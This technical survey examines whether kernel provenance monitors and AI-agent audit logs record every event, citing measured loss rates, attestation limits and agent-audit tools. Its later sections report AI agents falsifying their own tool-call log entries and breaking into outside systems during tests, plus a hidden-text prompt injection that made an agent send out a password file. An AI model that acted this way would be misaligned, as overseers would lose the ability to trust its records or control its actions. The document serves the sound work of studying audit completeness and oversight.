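If a monitor logs every time a process opens a device file, an auditor who finds no such entry can conclude that no program used the hardware directly, but only if the log has kept every entry. A hook can produce a correct entry that never reaches the disk, and on a busy machine this can happen to most events.

### The path of an entry

In Hi-Fi, LPM and CamFlow, a user-space program takes entries from the kernel buffer and stores them or sends them to another machine. If it writes to a local file, the kernel holds the data in its page cache and copies it to disk later, by default within about half a minute.

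A power failure destroys any entries still in memory. If the user-space program crashes, it loses the entries it has read but not yet stored. Pohly and colleagues have Linux restart Hi-Fi's handler after a crash, and the buffer keeps new entries until then if it has room. Entries can also be lost without a fault if the hooks produce them faster than the program can store them and the buffer fills.

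### Discarding entries or holding up programs

When the buffer is full, a recorder must either discard entries or block the programs that cause them. Elladan (2001), in *Re: Linux C2-Style Audit Capability*, wrote on the Linux kernel mailing list that only blocking was acceptable, because otherwise anyone could disable logging by flooding it with pointless events. But blocking can cause a deadlock. The program that empties the buffer also reads and writes files, and if the kernel logs those actions, the program may wait for space that only it can free.

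| System | Buffer | When the buffer is full |
|---|---|---|
| Hi-Fi | fixed size, set at boot | the collector can react, but the design relies on a large enough buffer |
| LPM | kernel relay buffer | the kernel refuses the operation |
| CamFlow | kernel ring buffer | entries go missing, according to later tests |
| Linux audit | queue of 64 records by default | the process waits, then the kernel discards the record and follows a failure setting |

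Bates and colleagues state that if a machine running LPM runs out of resources for recording, the kernel will disallow all operations and the host will stop working, so the record stays accurate. This depends on how the module is written, because Linux's standard function for writing to a relay returns no result, and the module has to check for space itself before it can refuse an operation. Some hooks can't refuse at all, such as the one that runs when the kernel frees a credential. Refusal also doesn't prevent the loss of an entry after it has entered the buffer.

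LPM could also run into the deadlock that Elladan described. It marks its recorder as opaque, like Hi-Fi's handler, so the recorder's own reads don't fill the buffer. But LPM can store entries in PostgreSQL or Neo4j, where a separate database server does the writing. Unless the administrator exempts that server too, its writes need buffer space for their own entries. If the buffer were full, LPM would refuse those writes, so the recorder could store nothing and the buffer would stay full.

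Linux's built-in audit subsystem has a limit on its record queue, which distributions often raise above 64 records. When the queue is over its limit, a process that needs to add a record sleeps for up to a minute by default. If there is still no room, the kernel discards the record and adds one to a count of lost records that the administrator can read. It then follows the failure setting: 0 continues silently, 1 prints a warning, and 2 halts the machine with a kernel panic.

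Even the panic setting does not guarantee a complete log. The audit subsystem writes its record as a system call finishes, after the operation has happened, and the panic destroys any records still in the queue. LPM's hook runs before the operation and can block it.

### How long a buffer lasts

Suppose events arrive at a rate λ and the recorder stores them at a lower rate μ. If the buffer holds *B* bytes and each entry takes *s* bytes, an empty buffer fills after

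`T = B / (s × (λ − μ))`

From then on, a recorder that discards entries loses a share of 1 − μ/λ.

Sekar, Kimm and Aich, in *eAudit* (2024), provide realistic figures. They estimated that sysdig, a widely used monitoring tool, processes about a million records a second, and they measured its records at 175 bytes on average. Suppose a recorder like this has a 16 MB buffer, and programs produce two million events a second. The buffer holds about 91,000 records and the backlog grows by a million a second, so loss begins after 0.09 seconds. From then on, the recorder loses half of all events. The other rows change one quantity at a time:

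| Events per second | Record size | Buffer | Time until loss begins | Share lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 175 bytes | 16 MB | 0.09 s | 50% |
| 2 million | 17 bytes | 16 MB | 0.94 s | 50% |
| 2 million | 175 bytes | 768 MB | 4.4 s | 50% |
| 17 million | 175 bytes | 16 MB | 0.006 s | 94% |

A larger buffer can absorb a short burst completely, but under steady overload it only delays the loss. Smaller records usually also make the recorder faster, which the table does not show.

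For a system that refuses operations, *T* is the time until programs start to fail. Bates and colleagues observed LPM's recorder processing up to 400,000 events a second when it wrote compressed files, and over 150,000 when it built a searchable graph in memory. At a steady 300,000 events a second, a recorder writing compressed files could keep up, but a machine building the graph might eventually refuse operations.

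### Measured losses

Sekar and colleagues measured event losses on a two-core machine with two simple programs: Postmark, a simulated mail server that Bates and colleagues also ran, and shbm, a shell script that repeatedly starts the `echo` program. On Postmark, CamFlow lost about 66% of events. ProvBPF, which captures similar events with eBPF (a Linux facility for loading small, checked programs into the kernel), lost about 98%.

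CamFlow began to lose entries when its user-space service reached 100% processor use. It captured everything only after the researchers slowed shbm by a factor of 8 and postmark by a factor of 16. These figures are estimates, because CamFlow's entries do not correspond one to one with system calls. The researchers counted only process starts, file creations and file deletions. They also ran CamFlow and ProvBPF in a virtual machine, which may have slowed them.

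The losses cast doubt on earlier measurements of overhead, because a recorder can appear fast by discarding events it should record. When Sekar and colleagues ran postmark at full speed, CamFlow's overhead roughly matched the figure its developers had published, but CamFlow was discarding most of the events.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation*, tested larger machines by running one process per core, each calling `write` repeatedly for 30 seconds. Sysdig lost about a third of the events on one core and nearly 99% on 32 cores, because a single thread processed the events from every core. With the largest buffers the system could support, 768 MB per core, it still lost 86 to 88% on the 32-core machines.

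*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) found similar losses when comparing the team's own collector, Nitro, with existing systems under the same conditions. Houssel and colleagues (2026) concluded that most of the tools they examined cannot guarantee the integrity and availability of the events they capture.

| Source | Recorder | Workload | Events lost |
|---|---|---|---|
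| Sekar and colleagues | CamFlow | postmark, single-threaded | about 66% |
| | ProvBPF | postmark, single-threaded | about 98% |
| | sysdig | seven programs on up to 12 cores | over 95% at worst |
| | Linux audit | postmark and shbm | none, but programs ran 5 to 8 times slower |
| | eAudit | seven programs on up to 12 cores | none |
| Jiang and colleagues | sysdig | repeated writes, 1 core | 31–33% |
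| | sysdig | repeated writes, 32 cores | 98.5–98.9% |
| | LTTng, a kernel tracing tool | repeated writes, 32 cores | 60–72% |
| | Linux audit | repeated writes | nearly all |
| | NoDrop | repeated writes, 1 to 32 cores | none |
| Zhao and colleagues | Nitro | stress tests | almost none |
| | other systems | the same tests | 31–98% |

The two results for Linux audit look contradictory, but they probably differ because the audit subsystem made programs wait in one test, while in the other the wait timed out or none was configured. The load was also much heavier in the second test. The claim that Linux audit loses no events therefore applies to a particular configuration and workload. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues classify CamFlow as a system that puts integrity before performance, because it can use more threads as the load grows, yet Sekar and colleagues found heavy losses when they tested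 it.

Most of these workloads are stress tests, and an ordinary machine is usually less busy. When Sekar and colleagues compiled the Linux kernel on up to 12 cores, sysdig mostly kept up, because compilers spend most of their time computing and make relatively few system calls.

A busy program can cause the log to lose entries from a quieter program on the same server. Jiang and colleagues ran two web applications on one server, kept the first busy with 20 simulated visitors, and then made a remote connection to the second. In all 120 trials, sysdig recorded nothing about that connection. Giving each application its own share of processor time only reduced the failures to 115 in 120 trials, because both applications' events still went through the same collector.

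### Collectors that keep up

eAudit avoids loss by reducing the work for each event. On the researchers' 12-core machine, adding a message to the shared buffer took about 0.8 microseconds and waking the user-space program took about 2.9. Doing both for every event would limit a recorder to about 270,000 events a second. eAudit instead collects 100 records in a small cache for each core and moves them together, and it wakes the program once every eight batches. The cost per event falls to

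`0.8/100 + 2.9/800 ≈ 0.012 microseconds`

eAudit's records average 17 bytes, compared with 850 for Linux audit. It lost up to 60% of events on 12 cores without its caches, but none with them, even when a test program made about 17 million system calls a second. The test programs took 18% longer on average with eAudit running, or 5.8% longer excluding the three designed to make as many calls as possible.

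This result covers only the events that eAudit observes. eAudit attaches to the entry and exit of 80 system calls, partly because Ubuntu's standard kernel does not enable eBPF programs at the LSM hooks. Attaching there brings back the race in which a program changes a file name after the recorder has read it. Houssel and colleagues found that 282 of the 407 system calls in Linux 6.14 take at least one pointer into the process's own memory, and in 96 of them the pointer leads to a file name or file handle.

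The list of 80 calls also omits `sendfile`, which copies data from a file to a socket inside the kernel. If a program sent a payroll file this way, eAudit's log would show only that the program had opened the file and connected to another machine, even if eAudit stored every record it made. eAudit has much better log retention than CamFlow, but weaker coverage of the paths that data can take.

NoDrop, the collector that Jiang and colleagues built, makes each thread write out its own records. When a thread's buffer fills, the kernel pauses the thread and runs a small piece of code inside it to do the writing. A program that produces many events therefore slows mainly itself. For comparison, the researchers modified sysdig to pause a process whenever its event buffer was full. This version also lost no events, but in one test it cut the performance of another user's web application by up to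 83.7%.

NoDrop slowed applications by 6.58% on average compared with unmodified Linux, though postmark slowed by 19 to 31% in several configurations. NoDrop also extends the trusted computing base into every monitored process, because the code that writes out the records shares the process's memory. It protects this code with random addresses and a processor feature that restricts access to parts of memory. Records leave a thread's buffer only when the buffer is full or the thread ends, so a process that generates few records could keep its latest ones in memory for hours, and a power failure would destroy them.

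Nitro adds a way to detect missing records. It updates a cryptographic tag in the kernel for each record, and an auditor later recomputes the tag from the stored log. If a record has disappeared after Nitro tagged it, the two tags should not match. The auditor still couldn't tell whether the machine was overloaded or somebody deleted the record, and the tag doesn't cover a flow that never passed a hook. Tagging also takes time. When Zhao and colleagues added it to eAudit, eAudit began to lose significant amounts of data, which suggests that it has limited spare capacity.

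### Measured boot and attestation

A fast collector is no help if the kernel beneath it misbehaves. LPM assumes that the kernel is honest when installed and relies on SELinux to keep ordinary programs, including those run by an administrator, from altering it or the recorder. Bates and colleagues add a measured boot, which lets another machine check what software started:

1. The firmware computes a cryptographic hash of the next component before running it, and each component does the same for the one after it, up to the kernel.
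2. IMA, the kernel's file-hashing system, does the same for user-space programs, including the recorder.
3. A security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) combines these hashes in its registers.
4. On request, the TPM signs the register values, and the other machine compares them with the values expected from approved software.

Software cannot simply write a new value into one of these registers. It can only add a measurement *m* to the existing value:

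`new value = hash(old value, m)`

A program that starts later can't erase the measurement of one that started earlier. A signed report of the measurements, called an attestation, proves which code the machine loaded if the hardware is sound and the measurements cover everything that matters.

Attestation does not prove how the loaded code behaved afterwards. Suppose a server loads the approved kernel and recorder at 9:00, and at 14:00 a faulty driver overwrites part of the monitor's memory and disables a hook. An attestation at 15:00 gives the same values as before, because no new program has been loaded. The values would also be correct if the recorder were discarding two-thirds of its events. They would not reveal an administrator's capture filters either, unless the machine also measured its configuration files.

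Bates and colleagues argue that the only way to disable LPM is to restart the machine with a different kernel, which an attestation would reveal. Their argument holds only if no program can exploit a flaw in the running kernel. SELinux is part of that kernel, and the missing check on `remap_file_pages` let programs bypass one of its rules for years. Pasquier and colleagues say that a cloud provider should consider adding attestation to CamFlow, and they assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

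### Write-once storage

If the log is kept on write-once storage, as Pohly and colleagues suggest, an intruder who takes over the kernel cannot change entries already stored but may destroy those still in memory. Sekar and colleagues found an average of about 430 records waiting in eAudit's buffers during single-core tests and about 1,000 during 12-core tests. For sysdig, the averages were 35,000 and 188,000.

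After 14:00, the storage preserves whatever the compromised kernel sends, true or false. To know which entries to trust, an investigator needs independent evidence of when the kernel was compromised. The intruder's later actions may be missing from the log even though nobody has altered the stored entries.

Write-once storage also fills up quickly, because an administrator cannot delete old entries. In three minutes of the postmark benchmark, sysdig produced 9 GB of text, Linux audit 26 GB and CamFlow 41 GB. At a tenth of that rate, sysdig would still produce more than 400 GB a day, and companies often discover intrusions only after months.

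### Capture from a hypervisor

HProve, the system presented in *A Hypervisor Level Provenance System to Reconstruct Attack Story*, does not trust the monitored kernel. It runs the whole machine in an emulator, records the unpredictable events that affect execution, and later replays the same execution with analysis code added. During the replay, HProve records which memory the kernel gave to each loadable module and which instructions changed the system call table, the list that directs each call to its code. If such an instruction lies in a module's memory, HProve attributes the change to that module.

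In one test, a malicious module called Kbeast changed ten entries in the table, including those for opening, reading and writing files, and HProve traced the changes to it. A monitor that relied on LSM hooks would not have recorded these changes, because no hook runs when kernel code writes directly to kernel memory. HProve identified the changes made by ten of the twelve malicious programs in the tests but missed those made by the other two, which altered different parts of the kernel.

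Replay took about 30 minutes for each minute of recorded execution. That may be acceptable in an investigation, but not for LPM's file-transfer program, which has to check a file's ancestors before sending it.

HProve also omits most of what a provenance monitor normally records. A hypervisor has direct access to memory addresses and processor instructions, but it needs detailed knowledge of the kernel to interpret them as files, pipes and processes. A compromised kernel can make that interpretation wrong. HProve avoids much of the problem by tracking only a few hundred addresses in the system call table, so its output does not show that `head` wrote to a pipe or that a web server read a payroll file.

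In principle, replay could also recover flows that no hook can capture. It repeats each of the program's memory accesses, so it could show which process wrote data to a shared segment and which one read it. HProve does not do this. It also does not record the state of emulated devices, so it cannot replay the code that operates them.

In *HProve*, a longer account of the system, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2019) argue that a hypervisor is easier to trust than a kernel because it generally contains less code. Their guarantee does not cover attacks on the hypervisor. Their prototype is based on QEMU, a large emulator that supports many kinds of hardware, so it does not clearly satisfy Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to analyse.

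## What completeness ensures for the audit trail of an AI agent

An investigator can use a complete provenance record to show that an AI agent never touched a certain file on a machine. The record only narrows down the possible sources of one of the agent's outputs, and undoing the agent's changes also requires a copy of the old contents.

### Inference from absence

"The agent never touched `payroll.csv`" is a conclusion drawn from finding nothing. The investigator searches the record for a path from the file to the agent's processes, finds none, and concludes that none of its data reached them. With *A* as the set of flows that happened and *R* as the set that the record implies, the inference is:

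`if A ⊆ R and (payroll, agent) ∉ R, then (payroll, agent) ∉ A`

The condition *A* ⊆ *R* requires all three completeness properties: hook coverage, flow coverage and log retention. "Touched" means more than "read", so the record must include deletions, renames and permission changes, even though these copy no file contents.

Showing that the agent read the file is much easier than showing that it did not, because one trustworthy entry is enough. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) proves this difference by comparing two possible worlds. In one, the agent keeps to its permissions, while in the other it also takes a forbidden action, which its operator leaves out of the log. The log is the same in both worlds, so an auditor cannot tell from the log alone which world is real. This applies even to a signed log with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a cryptographic hash of the previous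 one so that later edits can be detected.

To support the claim, the auditor needs independent records that would show any forbidden action. The paper cites an experiment with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications in the log kept by an agent's own software. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the agent's software revealed all 28.

### Sources and repairs

Completeness gives much weaker support to a claim such as "this summary came from the payroll file", because a path in the record means only that data could have flowed. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) gives the example of an information barrier between two parts of an organisation. A bare log of actions cannot show whether the barrier held, because it does not connect sources with destinations. A complete provenance record can show that the barrier held if no path crosses it, but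 a path that does cross it does not prove that the barrier failed.

Agents make this problem worse because an agent framework, the program that passes messages between a model and its tools, is usually one long-running process. Suppose it reads the payroll file, sends the contents to the model, and then runs 50 commands on the model's instructions over the morning. A record that treats the framework as a black box lists the payroll file as a possible source of everything those commands wrote. Looking inside the framework would not remove most of these links, since any reply from the model could depend on anything it had received earlier.

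To undo the agent's changes, an administrator needs a list of every file that the agent's processes wrote, created, renamed or deleted. If the list omits a write, an altered file may stay in place. The list must also include every file that a process could have changed through a shared, writable mapping. A false entry does less harm, because the administrator only restores a file that the agent had not changed, though this may discard someone else's later edits. The old contents must come from a backup or snapshot, since a provenance record does not normally keep them.

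### One tool call

The following session is invented for illustration, including its numbers. An agent makes a single tool call, which runs a script called `build.sh`. The framework's log has one entry with the time, the command, the exit status and the last few lines of output. The kernel record contains the following:

| Step | What happens | Flows in the kernel record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A shell reads the script and starts three programs | `build.sh → shell`, then an edge to each program |
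| 2 | `installer` reads a password file and contacts a package server | `deploy.token → installer → socket` |
| 3 | `installer` downloads a library | `socket → installer → library` |
| 4 | `compiler` reads 212 source files and writes a program | 212 edges into `compiler`, then `compiler → app` |
| 5 | `indexer` adds rows to a database | `indexer → build.db-wal`, and a mapping of `build.db-shm` |
| 6 | `watcher`, which a developer started the day before, reads the new rows and updates a web page | `build.db-wal → watcher → status.html`, and a mapping of `build.db-shm` |

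The database uses SQLite, a library that programs include to store data in ordinary files. In its write-ahead-log mode, SQLite appends new content to a separate log file, here `build.db-wal`. A reader takes each page from this log or, if the log has no suitable copy, from the main database file. The processes share an index in `build.db-shm` to find pages quickly. According to SQLite's documentation, they map this file into memory and do not use it as a file.

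A monitor that ignored shared memory would still connect `indexer` to `watcher`, because the rows travel through the log file by ordinary writes and reads. It would miss only what passes through the index, normally page locations and the information processes use to coordinate. But a hostile program could write other data there, so a complete record also needs the edges `indexer → build.db-shm → watcher`. If a single process has exclusive use of the database, SQLite keeps the index in that process's own memory, and there is no shared file to track.

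The database also complicates the repair. Committed changes stay in the log file until some process copies them into `build.db`. If `watcher` copies them, the record contains `watcher → build.db`, and none of the processes that the agent started writes to `build.db`. An administrator who restored only the files that those processes wrote would leave the agent's rows in the database. A forward trace from `indexer` would find them by following `build.db-wal`. The administrator also has to deal with the log file, which can remain on disk after a program shuts down badly and may still hold committed changes.

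The two records support different conclusions:

| Conclusion | Framework's log | Kernel record |
|---|---|---|
| The model asked for `build.sh` to run | yes, if the log is honest | no, only that the framework started it |
| `compiler` read the source files and wrote `app` | no | yes |
| The contents of `deploy.token` left the machine | no | possible, because `installer` read the file before sending |
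| Rows from this session are in `build.db` | no | possible, through `build.db-wal` |
| No process in the session read `payroll.csv` | no | yes, if all three completeness properties hold throughout the session |
| These are all the files to restore | no | yes, on the same condition, if the list includes writable mappings |

A shell command declared in the framework's log does not prove that the corresponding process executed, as Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave*. The log may also be easy to alter, since most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026).

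An audit trail can omit most of an agent's actions when a single entry stands for many of them. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, gave an agent a tool that runs a script of many operations in one call. The agent took 85.6% of its 1,283 actions through this tool, and a different model took 97.0%. The agent's trace and a gateway's log each recorded one call per script.

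An audit trail can also record an action in too little detail to be of much use. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that shows a database call but omits the query and the result. The paper therefore measures separately whether an action appears in the record and whether its entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action.

### Joining the two records

An investigator usually needs both the record of the request and the record of its effects, and has to match them. For example, if the agent runs two builds at once, the investigator must work out which tool call started which compiler.

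ExecWeave compares the command in a tool call with the processes that started soon afterwards, within three seconds by default. It adds a link, labeled as an inference, only if exactly one process matches. An incomplete record can therefore lead to a false link as well as a missing one. If the real process is missing from the record but a similar one is present, ExecWeave links the tool call to the wrong process, as Wong and Chen confirmed in tests with artificial events.

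### What agent-audit systems record

ExecWeave collects machine events in two ways. Its portable collector checks the running processes and connections at intervals, so it can miss anything that starts and ends between two checks. If it checked every 250 milliseconds, it would miss a process lasting 25 milliseconds about nine times in ten. On Linux, ExecWeave can instead use `strace` to follow supported system calls, though this version records that a process opened a file but not which bytes it read or wrote.

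Wong and Chen tell users not to treat missing events as proof that nothing happened. Unusually, they also tested for missed events directly, by starting processes that lasted from 5 milliseconds to one second, with 30 trials for each combination of duration and checking interval. They confirmed that the portable collector has a blind window between checks. The collector also slowed all three workloads, with median increases in running time of 62% to 409%.

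In *AgentSight*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) make the much stronger claim that with monitoring in the kernel "no system action from process creation to file I/O goes unobserved". AgentSight uses eBPF to read the agent's messages to and from the model inside encryption libraries such as OpenSSL, before encryption or after decryption. It also records new processes and selected system calls, such as those for opening files and making connections.

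AgentSight's design does not support this. The system calls named in the paper would show that a program opened a file, but not that it later read the file or changed it through a memory mapping. AgentSight also keeps only events from the agent and its descendants, so in the build session it would omit `watcher`'s events, including any copying of the agent's rows into `build.db`.

AgentSight's overhead averaged 2.9% over three tasks. In one of three case studies, hidden text on a web page tricked an agent into sending a password file to a server, and AgentSight captured the whole attack. The evaluation did not measure how many events AgentSight missed.

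*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) marks the agent's process and lets the mark spread to its children, to any regular file that a marked process writes, and to any process that reads a marked file. The mark would spread along the rows from `indexer` to `watcher`, even though the agent did not start `watcher`. The monitor acts when an operation finishes and ignores reads and writes that moved no bytes.

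Agent-Warden does not yet cover pipes, network connections, shared memory, memory mappings or io_uring, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge, so it would not record that `installer` sent anything to the package server. A file's mark also lasts only as long as the kernel keeps the file's inode in memory. If memory runs short or the machine restarts, the mark disappears and processes that read the file later do not inherit it. Agent-Warden over-approximates when a child process ends, by marking the parent even if the parent used nothing that the child produced.

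Cui and colleagues ran one prepared chain of events 30 times on each combination of two monitor versions and two processor types. Agent-Warden reconstructed the chain every time. They built the chain from operations that the monitor supports, so the test shows that it works reliably on those operations but could not have revealed a path that it misses. They do not report how many entries the monitor loses under load.

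Houssel and colleagues consider eBPF programs at the LSM hooks the best choice for capturing provenance, partly because the kernel has already copied the arguments by the time these hooks run. They leave measuring whether the resulting graphs are complete enough for forensic use to future work.

Other systems watch the agent's commands and messages. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a study of actions that go beyond the user's request, puts recording substitutes for commands such as `rm` and `curl` ahead of the real ones in the shell's search path. It also uses the agent's official event stream and snapshots. The paper requires complete coverage because any action the observer misses is also missing from the verdict. But a script could avoid the substitute by calling `rm` by its full path or deleting a file without `rm`. A snapshot could reveal the deletion, but not that a script had read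 a file without changing it.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes its evidence as "complete by construction". This claim covers the system's decisions about what an agent may do. The build session might involve just one such decision, to allow `build.sh`, and the evidence for it could be complete without mentioning any of the files.

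### Loss and tampering in agent logs

Several recorders protect their entries well but do not guarantee that every event produces one. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) reviews how they behave when part of the recording system fails:

- NovaFabric, which stores agent runs in sealed packages, never delays the agent. If its collector is unreachable, it drops events according to a stated policy. Its developers measured completeness only in normal operation.
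- A gateway for language models also keeps running when recording fails. Its first audit queue lost data in production without any warning.
- An authorisation system for tool calls refuses a call if it cannot reach a decision, but it writes the audit entry only after returning the decision, so a crash in between could lose the entry.
- *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) anchors its log on a blockchain to expose tampering. It guarantees the integrity of recorded events, but explicitly not that every event reaches the recorder.

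The review found no system that had measured completeness during such failures. Its title gives the alternative, which is that the system makes no decision if it cannot store a record. This resembles LPM's rule for a full buffer.

None of these agent-audit systems proves that its record covers every flow on the machine. The closest thing to a measurement of missing entries comes from Theodoro, who estimates how many actions no log recorded by comparing incomplete lists. The main estimate uses two lists, one of actions in the telemetry (the logs that the software components send out) and one of actions whose effects are still visible at the end of the session:

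`missing from both = (only in telemetry × only in end state) / in both`

Suppose 150 actions appear in both the telemetry and the end state, 100 only in the telemetry and 30 only in the end state. The end state shows 150 of the 250 actions in the telemetry, or 60%. If it also shows 60% of the actions that the telemetry missed, then the telemetry missed 50 actions, 20 of which appear in neither list.

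Theodoro tested this by replaying recorded agent sessions while stopping and restarting the components that forward the logs. On average, 6.8% of a run's actions reached no log. The method's 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs, whereas the agent's own trace never gave the true number. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical problems, such as the test laptop going to sleep. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300, too close to the study's 90% target to establish that the method meets it. Without the end state, the interval contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs.

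The estimate depends on lost actions being as likely as recorded ones to show in the end state. In a simulation, Theodoro made loss 20% more likely for actions that the end state could not show. The interval then contained the true number only 18.7% of the time, and the output gave no warning. An agent that chose which actions to hide could cause the same error. Even a correct estimate gives only a number, so it cannot rule out that reading `payroll.csv` was among the missing actions.

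### The records behind two investigations in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies mainly on a copy of the message board that the agents had used without permission and on about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning.

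These sources were enough to reconstruct how the agents found one another, divided up work and explained their decisions to join the attack. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times. To estimate how much was missing, they took 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts lacked a small part, often because a container had restarted.

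Some agents had also falsified entries for their own tool calls, which the investigators found in about 7% of the transcripts. All the falsifications they found were small, obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones, or that agents had deleted messages from the board. A separate record of the processes that ran could have exposed a falsified entry, unless the agents had also taken control of the kernel or the stored record.

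An inference from absence can fail when the records searched are incomplete, as happened in an investigation by Anthropic. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that a review of 141,006 test runs had found that Claude models entered the real systems of three organisations. The review had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and one of these contained a fourth incident. In September Anthropic reported a search of about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for review by a Claude model, which found no further cases of similar or worse severity. This conclusion is stronger than the earlier one, but it still depends on the transcripts containing the relevant actions and on the scans recognising them.

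Anthropic also withdrew its July explanation that the models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said it believed. To find out what influenced Claude Mythos 5, the researchers changed the evidence at chosen points in its transcript and reran the model from there. Signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge this but did not significantly change its actions. When the researchers inserted a line explicitly stating that a host was live on the public internet, the model no longer uploaded its malicious package by the original route. No log of the original session could have shown these effects, because finding them required comparing the model's behavior under different conditions.

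### What a record on the agent's machine cannot show

Even a complete record on the agent's machine ends at the network connection, so investigators can reconstruct the effects on a remote service only from evidence held there, such as the log of more than 17,000 attacker events that Hugging Face analysed. The record also cannot establish why the agent acted. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) adds that even a full reconstruction of the inputs cannot guarantee a unique explanation, because a model's decisions are partly random. The record cannot show which input influenced the model either. *HANSARD* (2026) explains that influence on an agent travels through natural-language content and leaves no edge that the kernel can observe.

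### What a completeness claim must specify

*No Decision Without a Record* mentions a draft standard for agent audit trails that now includes signed statements of completeness. A signature identifies who made the statement, but an auditor can check the statement itself only if it is specific enough to be wrong. For a kernel record, it needs to specify at least the following:

| Item | What the claim should state | Why it matters |
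|---|---|---|
| Kernel version | the exact version and any added patches | a hook may be missing in one release and present in the next |
| Object types | every type of container that the record covers, and known exclusions | a monitor that covers only regular files misses `installer → socket` |
| Hooks | the hooks that the monitor uses and the filters in force | a hook produces no entry if the monitor ignores it |
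| Shared state | when the monitor assumes that data can flow through mappings, shared memory and devices | otherwise a missing edge between two processes proves nothing |
| Full buffers | whether the monitor waits, refuses operations or discards entries, and how many it has lost | one discarded entry can break a trace |
| Trusted components | the kernel, the collector, the storage and anyone who can change them | whoever controls one of these may be able to remove evidence |
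| Start and end | when capture began and ended, and how it treats files and processes that already existed | `watcher` was running before the build session began |

A completeness claim for the build session might begin, "On this kernel build, from boot until 18:00, the record includes every possible flow between processes, regular files, pipes, sockets, message queues and shared memory." It would then list the hooks, state that the monitor refuses operations when its buffer is full, and name the components the auditor has to trust.

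A tester could then try to disprove the claim. One test program could copy a marked file through `tee`, another could pass the file's contents through `build.db-shm`, and a third could fill the buffer while reading the file. The claim is false if the resulting record is missing even one of these flows.
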